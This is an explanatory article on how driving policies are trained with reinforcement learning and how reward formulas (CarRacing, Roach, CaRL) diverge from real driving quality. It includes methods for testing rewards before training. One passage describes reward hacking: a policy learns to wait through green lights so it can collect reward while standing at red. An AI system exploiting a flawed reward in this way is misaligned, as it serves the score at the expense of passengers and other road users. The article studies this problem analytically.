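# Reward Signals as Proxies for Task Quality in Reinforcement Learning for Driving

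## How a driving policy is learned from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score. In driving, the program is a policy, a learned function that turns what the vehicle observes into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path for a separate controller to follow. The policy is nearly always a neural network. The score is the reward, a number the learner receives at every time step. Engineers write the reward formula to represent good driving, which is broader and vaguer than any formula. Training increases the reward, but whether the driving also improves depends a good deal on how well the engineers chose the formula.

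### Once round the training loop

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes an early, simple example of learning to drive from reward in a real car. A two-seat electric car with one forward-facing camera learned to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road, starting from a network with random weights. At each step, the policy received the camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed. Each attempt ended when the car left its lane and could not recover, so that the safety driver had to take over. Before the next attempt, the on-board computer made 250 small adjustments to the network in about 25 seconds, while the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane. The adjustments moved the policy towards actions that had led to more reward and away from those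 that had led to an early takeover.

An episode is a single drive from a start to a goal, a failure or a time limit. Ending an episode early (termination) is a strong signal even without a penalty, because a car that leaves the road after ten seconds receives no further reward. When the reward is speed, the total for an episode is the distance covered, so Kendall and colleagues were in effect training for distance travelled before a human stepped in.

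The rule for ending an episode can also leave a policy with no incentive to avoid crashing. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy whose reward was mainly progress along its route. In nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded traffic, every scene runs for 15 seconds even if the car has already finished its route. A car that finished early could gain no more reward, so it lost nothing by crashing. *CaRL* therefore added a constant bonus for every frame the car survived.

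### Return, discounting and expected return

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. In CarRacing, a small game that many people use to try out learning algorithms, the car loses 0.1 points every frame and gains 1000/N points the first time it visits each of the track's N tiles, according to Gymnasium's *Car Racing* documentation. A full lap in 732 frames therefore has a return of 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. Finishing the lap 100 frames sooner raises the return by ten points. On a track of 250 tiles, missing one tile lowers the return by four points, as much as taking 40 extra frames. The formula thus fixes how much covering the track counts relative to speed, whether or not anyone chose that ratio deliberately.

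Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less. Two drives by the same policy also turn out differently, because the traffic, the starting point and the policy's own random variation differ, so the target is an average over all of them, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t, T the number of steps in the episode and γ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Researchers cannot observe J directly, so they estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

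The discount factor sets how much future rewards count in training. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, at which a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) used 0.9896 with ten decisions a second, so a reward ten seconds ahead counts for about 35% and one thirty seconds ahead for about 4%. Discounting also favors faster progress, since the same stretch of road is worth more if the car covers it sooner. Jaeger and colleagues relied on this effect instead of adding a bonus for early arrival to their reward.

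### Proximal policy optimisation

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind many of the driving results. In each round, several copies of the simulator run the current policy in parallel to collect a batch of experience. The policy outputs a probability distribution over steering and pedal values, and the car acts on a random sample from it. This randomness provides exploration, which lets the policy find actions better than the ones it currently favours. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation, and an action's advantage is how much better things went than the critic predicted. PPO then splits the batch into mini-batches and, for each one, adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less.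 It goes over the batch a few times (each pass is an epoch) before discarding it. Because the old policy generated the batch, the data would become less relevant if the policy changed a lot. PPO therefore clips the update, so that once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction, typically 10 or 20%, moving it further does not improve the objective being optimised. Many versions also add a small bonus for randomness, the entropy bonus, to keep exploration from ending too early.

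In their largest CARLA run, Jaeger and colleagues collected 512 steps from each of 128 simulated environments per round, for a batch of 65,536 steps. They split each batch into four mini-batches and went over it three times, which updated the network twelve times per round. The full run of 300 million steps took roughly 4,600 rounds.

Researchers normally switch exploration off for testing; Jaeger and colleagues, for example, use the mean of the distribution. When training takes place on a real road, a safety driver has to sit through the exploration. Kendall and colleagues, who used a different algorithm and added random noise to its actions, had to balance the usefulness of the noise against the driver's comfort. Other studies also vary the algorithm, but the loop hardly changes. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*,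 reviewed about 100 papers that use the CARLA simulator and found that over 80% rely on model-free methods, which learn directly from experience without first building a model of how the world responds.

### Reward, metric and task quality

People who write about these systems often use "performance" to mean any of three things: reward, a metric, or task quality. The reward is what the learner receives in training. A metric is a number that evaluators compute, usually afterwards, to compare policies. CARLA's driving score, for example, is the share of the route the car completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Task quality is how good the driving is by the standards of the people it affects, and it has no agreed formula.

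*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a reward formula for driving would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. The people with a stake in the formula include passengers, cyclists, regulators and manufacturers, and the right weights differ between places and vehicles. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a given formula fits those people's interests and found none.

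A short hypothetical drive shows how much the three can differ. The route has one traffic light, and the policy was trained on the reward from Roach, an earlier and widely copied CARLA planner. The light is green when the car arrives, but the car stops and waits for it to turn red. It stays stopped through the red, moves off at the next green, and reaches the goal with abrupt throttle and braking but no collisions.

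This drive earns a large return because Roach's reward includes points for keeping to a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects those points at every step without risking a collision. Jaeger and colleagues saw policies with privileged input learn exactly this behavior, a case of reward hacking. The driving score is also decent, because the car completed the route and stands to lose points only for being too slow. The rough pedal work doesn't lower the score, which doesn't measure comfort. A passenger would call this bad driving, as would a driver stuck behind the car at the green light.

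If the policy had driven straight through on green with the same rough use of the pedals, its driving score would have been perfect and the passenger would still have been unhappy. The metric can therefore differ from task quality, just as the reward can differ from the metric. Anyone with the logs can check the gap between reward and metric by computing both on the same drives, and designers can narrow it by building the reward out of the metric, as Jaeger and colleagues largely did. The gap between metric and task quality is harder to close because doing so takes some judgement from outside the numbers. The metric can also underrate the policy's driving. For example, CARLA counts being rear-ended as the policy's fault even when the other car has run a red light.

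### What the policy sees, and where it drives

A policy's results are hard to interpret without knowing what input it received. With camera input, the network receives images from the driver's or vehicle's viewpoint and has to work out where the road and the other cars are, which it can get wrong. Privileged input consists of exact positions, maps or signals from the simulator, which give the network much of that information directly.

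CarRacing fits neither description well. It tests learning from pixels, but the policy receives a 96 by 96 pixel colour image taken from directly above, which gives it a view of the bends ahead that no driver has.

Gran Turismo is a commercial racing game with detailed car physics. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained for time trials, with one car on the track. The policy uses camera images and quantities that a car can sense on board, such as its own velocity. Lee and colleagues extended the approach to races against 19 opponents, using first-person images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

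CARLA is an open-source simulator of town and highway driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues released it in *CARLA* (2017) with a first reinforcement learning baseline, which trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving at ten frames a second. CARLA supplies simulated cameras and lidar (a laser range sensor), as well as the exact position and label of every object, so a policy can use either sensor data or the simulator's own records as input. Jaeger and colleagues gave their policy a 256-by-256-pixel overhead image showing the road, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights from 78 metres ahead to 50 metres behind. This is still privileged input, because the image is drawn from the simulator's records. They trained with CARLA's graphics switched off, so the policy had no camera images.

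The nuPlan benchmark uses recordings of real traffic to simulate 15-second scenes on real maps, in two dimensions and without camera images. The policy receives the map and the positions of other road users. Tests are closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions determine what it meets next. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for reacting to the car in front. NAVSIM, a later benchmark based on recorded drives, supplies real camera images and lidar. Its policy plans one path of a few seconds for each scene and never has to respond to the results, so NAVSIM is not a fully closed-loop test.

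A policy trained on a real car has no simulator to supply privileged input. Kendall and colleagues' full-sized car is one example. Another is the small remote-control car in *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023), which learned to drive fast round several courses from camera images with less than 20 minutes of on-site practice.

"Vision-based" describes the finished driver, but its training may use other information. In Lee and colleagues' set-up, the policy sees only the camera image and on-board sensor readings, but the critic, which is used only in training, receives the shape of the track ahead and the positions of nearby opponents. The reward also relies on privileged information from the game, including how far the car has moved along the centre line and how long it has touched a barrier. A real car has no such source. Kendall and colleagues note that the car's angle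 to its lane is likewise available in a game but not on a real road, which is one reason their reward needed only the speedometer and the safety driver.

### Training from scratch and training after imitation

Kendall and colleagues trained their network from scratch, as did Jaeger and colleagues. The weights start out random, so everything such a policy learns about driving comes through the reward. Most camera-based driving networks are instead trained by imitation learning, which *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) describes as the dominant method. Engineers record people driving and train the network to give the same commands for the same images. Imitation learning is vulnerable to distribution shift. If the people always drove near the middle of the lane, the network has no examples of getting back there, and its own small errors carry it into situations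 missing from the recordings. A policy trained by closed-loop reinforcement learning continually encounters the results of its own errors and can learn to correct them.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the policy first imitates people and then continues training on a reward. FastRLAP also pre-trained its policy, but on other driving data and without expert demonstrations to copy.

How much a result reveals about the reward depends on whether the policy was trained from scratch or also learned from human drivers. Jaeger and colleagues discuss a reward that Lu and colleagues combined with imitation of human drivers. It penalized collisions and leaving the road but gave no reward for making progress. If a policy is trained from scratch with that reward, among traffic that reacts to it, the best policy is to stay parked. Lu and colleagues' policy did drive, partly because it also imitated human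 drivers and partly because of a quirk of the simulator, in which recorded cars run into anything that stands still.

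## What driving reward functions contain

Nearly every driving reward includes a term for progress, because without one the best policy can be to stay parked. Designers differ in which other terms they add and how they combine them all. The formulas for CarRacing, Roach and CaRL cover most of the range, from a game with an empty track to town driving among other cars.

### Three formulas

CarRacing has the shortest formula. The Gymnasium documentation lists a penalty of 0.1 points per frame and a reward of 1000/N points for each new tile. A car that drives so far off the track that it leaves the playfield receives −100 for that step, and its episode ends. Otherwise an episode lasts at most 1,000 frames, so a car that never moves also loses 100 points. The documentation counts the task as solved at an average return of 900, which is the score for a full lap that takes all 1,000 frames.

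Driving beside the track carries no penalty of its own. In the current version, however, a lap is complete only when the car has visited every tile, so a car that cuts a corner and skips a tile keeps losing 0.1 points per frame until it comes around again or runs out of time.

Roach drives among other traffic. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained it with PPO on privileged input, an overhead image drawn from CARLA's records, and then used it to teach a camera-driven policy. Its reward is a sum:

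$$r = \left(1 - \frac{|s - s_{\text{desired}}|}{6}\right) - 0.5\,\Delta_p - \Delta_r - a + r_{\text{terminal}}$$

Here s is the car's speed in metres per second, Δp its distance in metres from the centre line of the planned route, and Δr the angle in radians between its heading and that line. The term a is 0.1 whenever the steering command changes noticeably from one step to the next, and zero otherwise. The last term applies only when an episode ends in failure. It is −1 − s for a collision, a red light or a stop sign, so a faster crash is penalised more. It is −1 if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the centre line or stands still for over 90 seconds.

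Hand-written rules set the desired speed. It is 6 m/s (21.6 km/h) on a clear road and falls linearly to zero as the car nears anything CARLA's built-in Autopilot would brake for, such as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a red light.

CaRL, the planner that Jaeger and colleagues trained on privileged input, has a reward built mostly by multiplication:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} \; - \; T$$

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed during that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 while the car complies with a requirement, and lower when it does not:

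- on the pavement or on the wrong side of the road, the factor is 0;
- outside junctions, it falls from 1 on the centre line of a lane to 0 on the lane marking;
- for speeding, it falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it;
- it is 0.5 if a one-second forecast, with everyone holding their speed, has the car hitting another road user;
- for comfort, it is 1 − 0.5n/6, where n is how many of six limits on acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and turning the car has exceeded.

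Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for over 90 seconds. T is 1 for collisions and red lights, and 0 for everything else.

### One drive under two rewards

This example uses an invented 300-metre drive with ten steps per second. The car stays in the centre of its lane throughout and changes speed instantly, which keeps the arithmetic simple. It stops for one red light, and near the end it drives at 36 km/h where the limit is 30. The table gives the undiscounted points for each stage.

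| Stage | Time | Distance | Roach reward | CaRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road at 6 m/s | 20 s | 120 m | 200 | 40 |
| Waiting at the red light | 20 s | 0 m | 200 | 0 |
| Clear road at 6 m/s | 20 s | 120 m | 200 | 40 |
| Speeding at 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6 s | 60 m | 20 | 5 |
| Whole drive | 66 s | 300 m | 620 | 85 |

The Roach reward gives one point for each step at the desired speed, even when that speed is zero, so almost a third of the return comes from standing at the light. This is the incentive behind the waits at green lights. Under the CaRL reward, waiting earns nothing and lowers the return only by delaying later rewards, which are then discounted more.

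The two rewards also score the speeding stage differently. At 10 m/s the car is 4 m/s above Roach's desired speed, so each step earns a third of a point instead of a full point. This score does not depend on the posted limit: on the same road, a lawful 8 m/s would earn two-thirds of a point, and 2 m/s would earn the same third as speeding at 10. CaRL's factor is based on the limit. At 6 km/h over, it is 0.25, which reduces the 20 points for the last 60 metres to 5. Driving faster covers more ground per second, but not enough to make up for the reduction. With a limit of L km/h, the points per second at speed v are proportional to v(1 − (v − L)/8), which falls as v rises above any limit higher than 8 km/h.

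If the car had instead run the red light at 6 m/s, both episodes would have ended at the light. Its CaRL return would be 40 − 1 = 39. Its Roach return would be at most 200 − 7 = 193, and somewhat less in practice because the desired speed drops as the car approaches the light. Both explicit penalties are small compared with the reward the car loses because the episode ends early.

### Safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules

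Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and set aside terms that only help the learner explore. The three formulas fit these categories roughly as follows.

| Category | CarRacing | Roach | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Penalty for leaving the playfield | Desired speed near obstacles; collision penalty | Collision ends the episode; time-to-collision factor |
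| Progress | New tiles; charge per frame | Desired speed on a clear road | Route completion |
| Comfort | None | Charge for steering changes | Comfort factor |
| Traffic rules | None | Desired speed at red lights; lane position and heading; red-light and stop-sign penalties | Lane and speeding factors; red lights and stop signs end the episode |

Roach's speed term appears in three of the four rows. A designer can't raise that term's weight to get more caution around pedestrians without also strengthening the incentive to drive at 6 m/s on an empty road.

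The simplest safety term in the literature is a fixed penalty for any collision, which gives a parking bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers scale the penalty with the square of the car's speed. Others also penalise near misses, for example when the time to collision falls below a threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend using both a collision penalty and a continuous measure of risk.

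Progress terms often reward speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Rewarding a shorter straight-line distance to the goal only partly solves this, because the correct road can bend away from the goal. CaRL solves it by rewarding distance along the planned route.

Comfort has no agreed standard that suits a reward formula, and Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications that leave it out. Two others penalise hard braking, and this penalty can work against avoiding a collision. A comfort term may also have little effect. CaRL's limit on braking in CARLA is 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, whereas its limit in nuPlan, taken from recordings of human drivers, is about 4 m/s². Jaeger and colleagues chose wide limits because nobody has measured what people find comfortable with CARLA's vehicle physics, and they accept that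 the result might be uncomfortable in a real car.

Reward terms for traffic rules mostly cover lane keeping and speed limits, and occasionally right of way. Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward that strictly enforced a speed limit, only ones whose penalty grew with the excess speed. They also found no mechanism for relaxing a rule when the situation calls for it, such as when a driver has to cross a line to get round a broken-down lorry.

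### Adding, multiplying and ending the episode

Most of the rewards in the review add their terms together, some with a weight on each:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{safety}} + w_2 r_{\text{progress}} + w_3 r_{\text{comfort}} + w_4 r_{\text{rules}}$$

No term in a sum of this kind has strict priority, so enough progress can make up for any loss of safety, at a rate the weights fix in advance. Knox and colleagues, who surveyed flaws in published rewards, give the example of a car stuck behind an obstacle that blocks the road. Suppose the car loses c points for every step it waits. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is c/(1 − 0.99), or 100c. If the penalty for a collision is smaller than 100c, driving into the obstacle gives a higher return than waiting.

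Raising the collision penalty fixes this case, but if the penalty is large enough, the best policy may be to stay put, because any movement carries some risk. The right balance also depends on the setting, but fixed weights are the same outside a school as on a motorway. Designers can estimate weights from recordings of human driving, but this requires varied data and a lot of computing.

Designers can avoid assigning weights to objectives by ranking them instead. In a lexicographic ordering, the learner considers a less important objective only after the more important ones have met their thresholds. Designers still have to choose the thresholds, and no two objectives can be equally important. Rulebooks, which Abouelazm and colleagues propose as a basis for future rewards, arrange rules in a graph of priorities and need no thresholds. Engineers have used rulebooks in conventional planning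 software.

CaRL's multiplication differs from both. When a factor is zero, the car earns nothing for that step however far it travels, so driving faster can't make up for being on the wrong side of the road. The total reward for route completion is also capped at 100, so the car can't collect it indefinitely, as it can collect reward at red lights in Roach.

Multiplication has its own weakness, because a stationary car has no progress to reduce. If the comfort factor applied only at the moment of braking, a violent stop at a light would barely reduce the reward. In CARLA, the comfort and time-to-collision factors therefore keep applying for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Exceeding one comfort limit while stopping in the invented drive would cut the remaining 45 points by a twelfth, to 41.25. The comfort factor also never drops below 0.5, because a policy early in training can't avoid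 jerky driving and would have no reward to learn from if the factor were zero.

When a collision ends an episode, discounting limits how much reward the car loses. Jaeger and colleagues trained in CARLA on routes of about one kilometre, where a car at 6 m/s earns 0.06 points per step. With their discount factor of 0.99, the car's future rewards are worth about 6 points when it is far from the destination. A collision there loses the car those points and adds the 1-point penalty T, which they kept small so that a policy would not score worse by driving than by staying still. The deterrent weakens towards the end of the route. With ten metres to go, a crash loses the car at most 2 points out of 100.

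Adding the reward terms worked better on one benchmark, nuPlan, whose own score includes a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort. Jaeger and colleagues tried a version of their reward that added these terms in the same proportions, and doubled the training to a billion steps. The score rose by about 2.5 points out of 100, though some of that may have come from the extra training. In preliminary CARLA experiments the additive version did worse, because a parked car already gets the full reward for comfort, speed and time to collision. In nuPlan the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so training is less likely to get stuck on a policy of standing still.

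### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds reward for behaviour that designers expect to help, on top of the reward for outcomes. Roach's heading term is an example. A policy that keeps the angle between the car and the lane small will learn to follow the road more easily, although passengers don't care about the angle itself.

Shaping can also mislead. If a policy gains points for every metre towards a goal and loses none for moving away, it can drive in circles and collect the points on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, which assigns a number to every state of the world. At each step from state s to state s′, the learner receives the extra reward

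$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of K steps, nearly everything cancels, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^K\,\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends solely on where the car started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive constant, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

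Roach's lane-position term penalises the car at every step instead of using potential-based shaping. If a car moves one metre off the centre line to pass a parked van, stays there for five seconds and moves back, the term subtracts 0.5 points per step, or about 25 points in all. With the potential Φ = −0.5Δp instead, the car would lose half a point moving out and recover it moving back, and the discounted total would be zero. But a car that always drove off centre would also lose almost nothing, so if people want lane-keeping for its own sake, it belongs in the main reward.

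The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which training may never reach, and gives little indication of how quickly a policy learns. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, but was much less sensitive to the scale of its reward terms.

### Frequent guidance or outcomes only

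The result of a rally stage is a time at the finish, a signal that Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered much too sparse to learn from. They trained a camera-driven policy in a commercial rally game, using small forward images and the car's speed, and gave it a reward at every frame. An earlier reward by another group had used only the speed v and the angle α between the car and the road. That did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail, since the rail runs parallel to the road. Jaritz and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance d from the middle of the road:

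$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d)$$

The policy quickly learned to stay in the middle and averaged 73 km/h over three varied tracks, but it did not learn the racing line. A driver following that line enters a bend wide and cuts close to the inside, because the gentler curve allows more speed. With d in metres, a car one metre from the middle gets no reward at any speed, so the formula discourages this line. Jaritz and colleagues attribute the failure to both the pull towards the centre and the network's lack of anticipation, so the reward may be only part of the explanation. They also tried a version that penalised distance only beyond the edge of the road, which leaves the choice of line to the policy.

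Shaping is meant to make learning feasible. When reward arrives rarely, the learner must work out which of hundreds of earlier actions earned it. Roach's speed term gives feedback at every step on whether the car is going too fast or too slowly. Zhang and colleagues report that this substantially helped both Roach and an earlier camera-driven policy by Toromanoff and colleagues. Several groups had also reported that simple rewards stopped working once other traffic was on the road.

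But the policy also learns the mistakes in the rules. Zhang and colleagues found that Roach slowed down on motorways for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the obstacle detector used to set the desired speed had counted them as hazards in training. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector did not cover vehicles and pedestrians on the right. They recommended a better detector or a reward that doesn't use one.

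A driving agent can sometimes learn a behavior without the separate reward term a designer might think it needs. Jaritz and colleagues' reward had no collision penalty, yet collisions became rarer during training because each one slowed the car.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the Roach reward with their own, simpler reward on the same CARLA benchmark, using five seeds for each. When PPO used mini-batches of 256 samples, the Roach reward led to a higher driving score, 34 against 21. With mini-batches of 1,024, the Roach reward's score fell to 2 and the simpler reward's rose to 38. Dense guidance therefore helped in the usual training set-up but not with the larger mini-batches, and the simpler reward later supported much longer training. Jaeger and colleagues tested only PPO, and they suspect that the simpler reward would be harder to use with algorithms that learn from one step to the next.

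Their reward also measures more than outcomes. It keeps a factor for distance from the lane centre, because without it the policy ignored lanes. In nuPlan, they had to loosen this factor to allow half a metre either way, since parked cars can make the exact centre a poor place to drive.

Both policies in this comparison had privileged input. A camera-driven policy must also learn to recognise lanes, lights and other cars, so it may need frequent guidance more than they did. Kendall and colleagues' car learned without such guidance, but it only had to follow a lane on an empty road.

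## Testing a reward function before training

Jaeger and colleagues compared two rewards by training policies on both, and which reward performed better depended on the mini-batch size. A designer can also test a reward function without training anything, by describing a few drives, calculating the return of each, and checking whether people would rank the drives the same way. This test involves no policy, so the result is the same whether the eventual driver will use camera images or privileged input.

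### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues tried this on published rewards in a survey that came out as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2023. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. Their eight checks and the results of each follow.

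| Check | What the designer looks for | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how to drive, added without a guarantee that the best policy stays the best | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Two drives that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards failed |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 were too lenient |
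| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward omits | No count given |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Terms or weights adjusted until the trained policy looks right | All 8 groups who described their process |
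| Incomplete description | Unreported parts of the training problem | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning that calls for a closer look. The mild loophole was the pull towards the middle of the road in Jaritz and colleagues' rally policy.

Some of the shaping terms were odd. One penalised having the turn signal on. Another penalised changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight kept the shaping terms separate from the reward for outcomes. Only three reported returns. Without returns, it's hard to tell whether bad driving came from poor learning or from a reward function that encouraged it.

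### A crash against a parked car

For the preference test, Knox and colleagues chose two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible). Under seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

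| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's first baseline | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CARLA, after imitation learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| CARLA, Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway driving and overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Rally game, Jaritz and colleagues | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
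| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing junctions | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Each row has its own scale, so values can only be compared within a row. The rewards in the last two rows pass the test. Knox and colleagues' appendix gives −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but that figure omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The table uses the value from the full formula, which agrees with their later results.

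Most of the failures happen because the car collects reward for speed or distance at every step but is penalized for a collision only once. In the roundabout task, the collision penalty was 10 points and a car at the ideal speed earned about 5 points per step, so it could make up for a crash in two steps, or 0.2 seconds. In CARLA's first baseline, the weight on collision damage was so small that the penalty for a total wreck was 0.00002 points, less than the car lost for leaving its lane on the way to the crash.

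To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues assumed that most CARLA routes were one kilometre long and that the car incurred no avoidable penalties before the crash. They did not discount future rewards. They expect that other reasonable choices would change the numbers but not the overall result.

The Roach and CaRL rewards also fail this test. On a one-kilometre route with a clear road, a car that crashes halfway at 6 m/s gets a Roach return of about 826, while a car that stays parked until it reaches the time limit for standing still gets −1. Under the CaRL reward, the returns are 49 for the crash and 0 for staying parked.

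In every row of the table, the completed drive has the highest return, so a policy that can drive safely gets the most reward by doing so. A failure therefore does not mean that a trained policy will crash on purpose. The order of the other two drives matters when the policy can't yet drive safely, or when conditions are too bad for anyone to do so. People sometimes decide not to drive in a severe storm, but under seven of these rewards a car would get a higher return by setting off than by not driving, even if it were certain to crash halfway.

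Preference tests can also expose flaws unrelated to crashes. Suppose the reward for progress is the share of the route covered, as it is in CaRL. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway. Another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both have the same expected reward for progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second service.

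### How many kilometres per crash

A reward can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Suppose a policy completes a share p of its drives and crashes halfway through the rest. The two options are equal when

$$G(\text{idle}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

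where G is the return of a drive. Solving for p gives the indifference point:

$$p = \frac{G(\text{idle}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

A policy that completes a larger share of its drives than this scores better by driving, and one that completes a smaller share scores better by staying parked. At the indifference point, there are p/(1 − p) completed drives for every crash, and the drive that ends in the crash covers half a route. On routes of length L, the distance per crash is therefore

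$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) L$$

A hypothetical reward function gives 1,000 points per kilometre, zero for staying parked and −1,000 for a crash. On a one-kilometre route, a completed drive earns 1,000 points and a crash halfway earns 500 − 1,000 = −500. The indifference point, where driving and staying parked have the same expected reward, is a completion probability of 500/1,500, or one third. At that probability, three drives on average cover 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 km and include two crashes, so a car that crashes once per kilometre scores the same as one that stays parked.

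The general rule is simple. If the reward pays c points per kilometre and subtracts K points for a crash, a completed drive earns cL and a crash halfway earns cL/2 − K. With zero for staying parked,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{K - cL/2}{cL} = \frac{K}{cL} - 0.5 \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{K}{c}$$

The route length cancels out, so the accepted distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. (If K is less than cL/2, there is no indifference point, because driving scores higher than staying parked even when a crash is certain.) To limit accepted crashes to one per 500,000 km at 1,000 points per kilometre, the penalty has to be 500 million points. At CaRL's rate of 100 points for a one-kilometre route, the penalty would have to be 50 million points, but it is actually 1.

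Penalising a car for standing still makes the reward more lenient about crashes. If the invented example deducted 200 points for staying parked, p would fall to 0.2 and the accepted distance per crash to 0.75 km.

Discounting can also weaken a crash penalty. Suppose the car in the same example drives at 10 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, earning one point per step, and crashes at step 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the driving is worth about 99 points from the start of the drive, but the 1,000-point penalty is worth only about 7, so driving and then crashing now scores higher than staying parked. The penalty regains its full weight just before the collision, so the learner still has a reason to brake, but it has little reason not to set off. Designers should run these tests both with the discount factor used in training and without discounting.

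Only the two rewards that passed the preference test have an indifference point. For LeTS-Drive, the indifference point is p = 0.9617, or about 25 completed trips per crash. Each trip is 40 metres long, so this equals 1.02 km per crash. For the junction-crossing reward, it is p = 0.8349 on trips of about 20 metres, or 0.11 km per crash.

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre. They may legally drive, but not drunk, so the crash rate society tolerates presumably lies between their usual rate and their rate when drunk. The estimate of the drunk rate assumes 37 times the normal risk. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers of that age and still score higher than one that stayed parked.

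The comparison is a little harsh because Jaritz and colleagues' reward was for a racing game, and because a metre of driving through a crowd or a junction is riskier than an average metre of road. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

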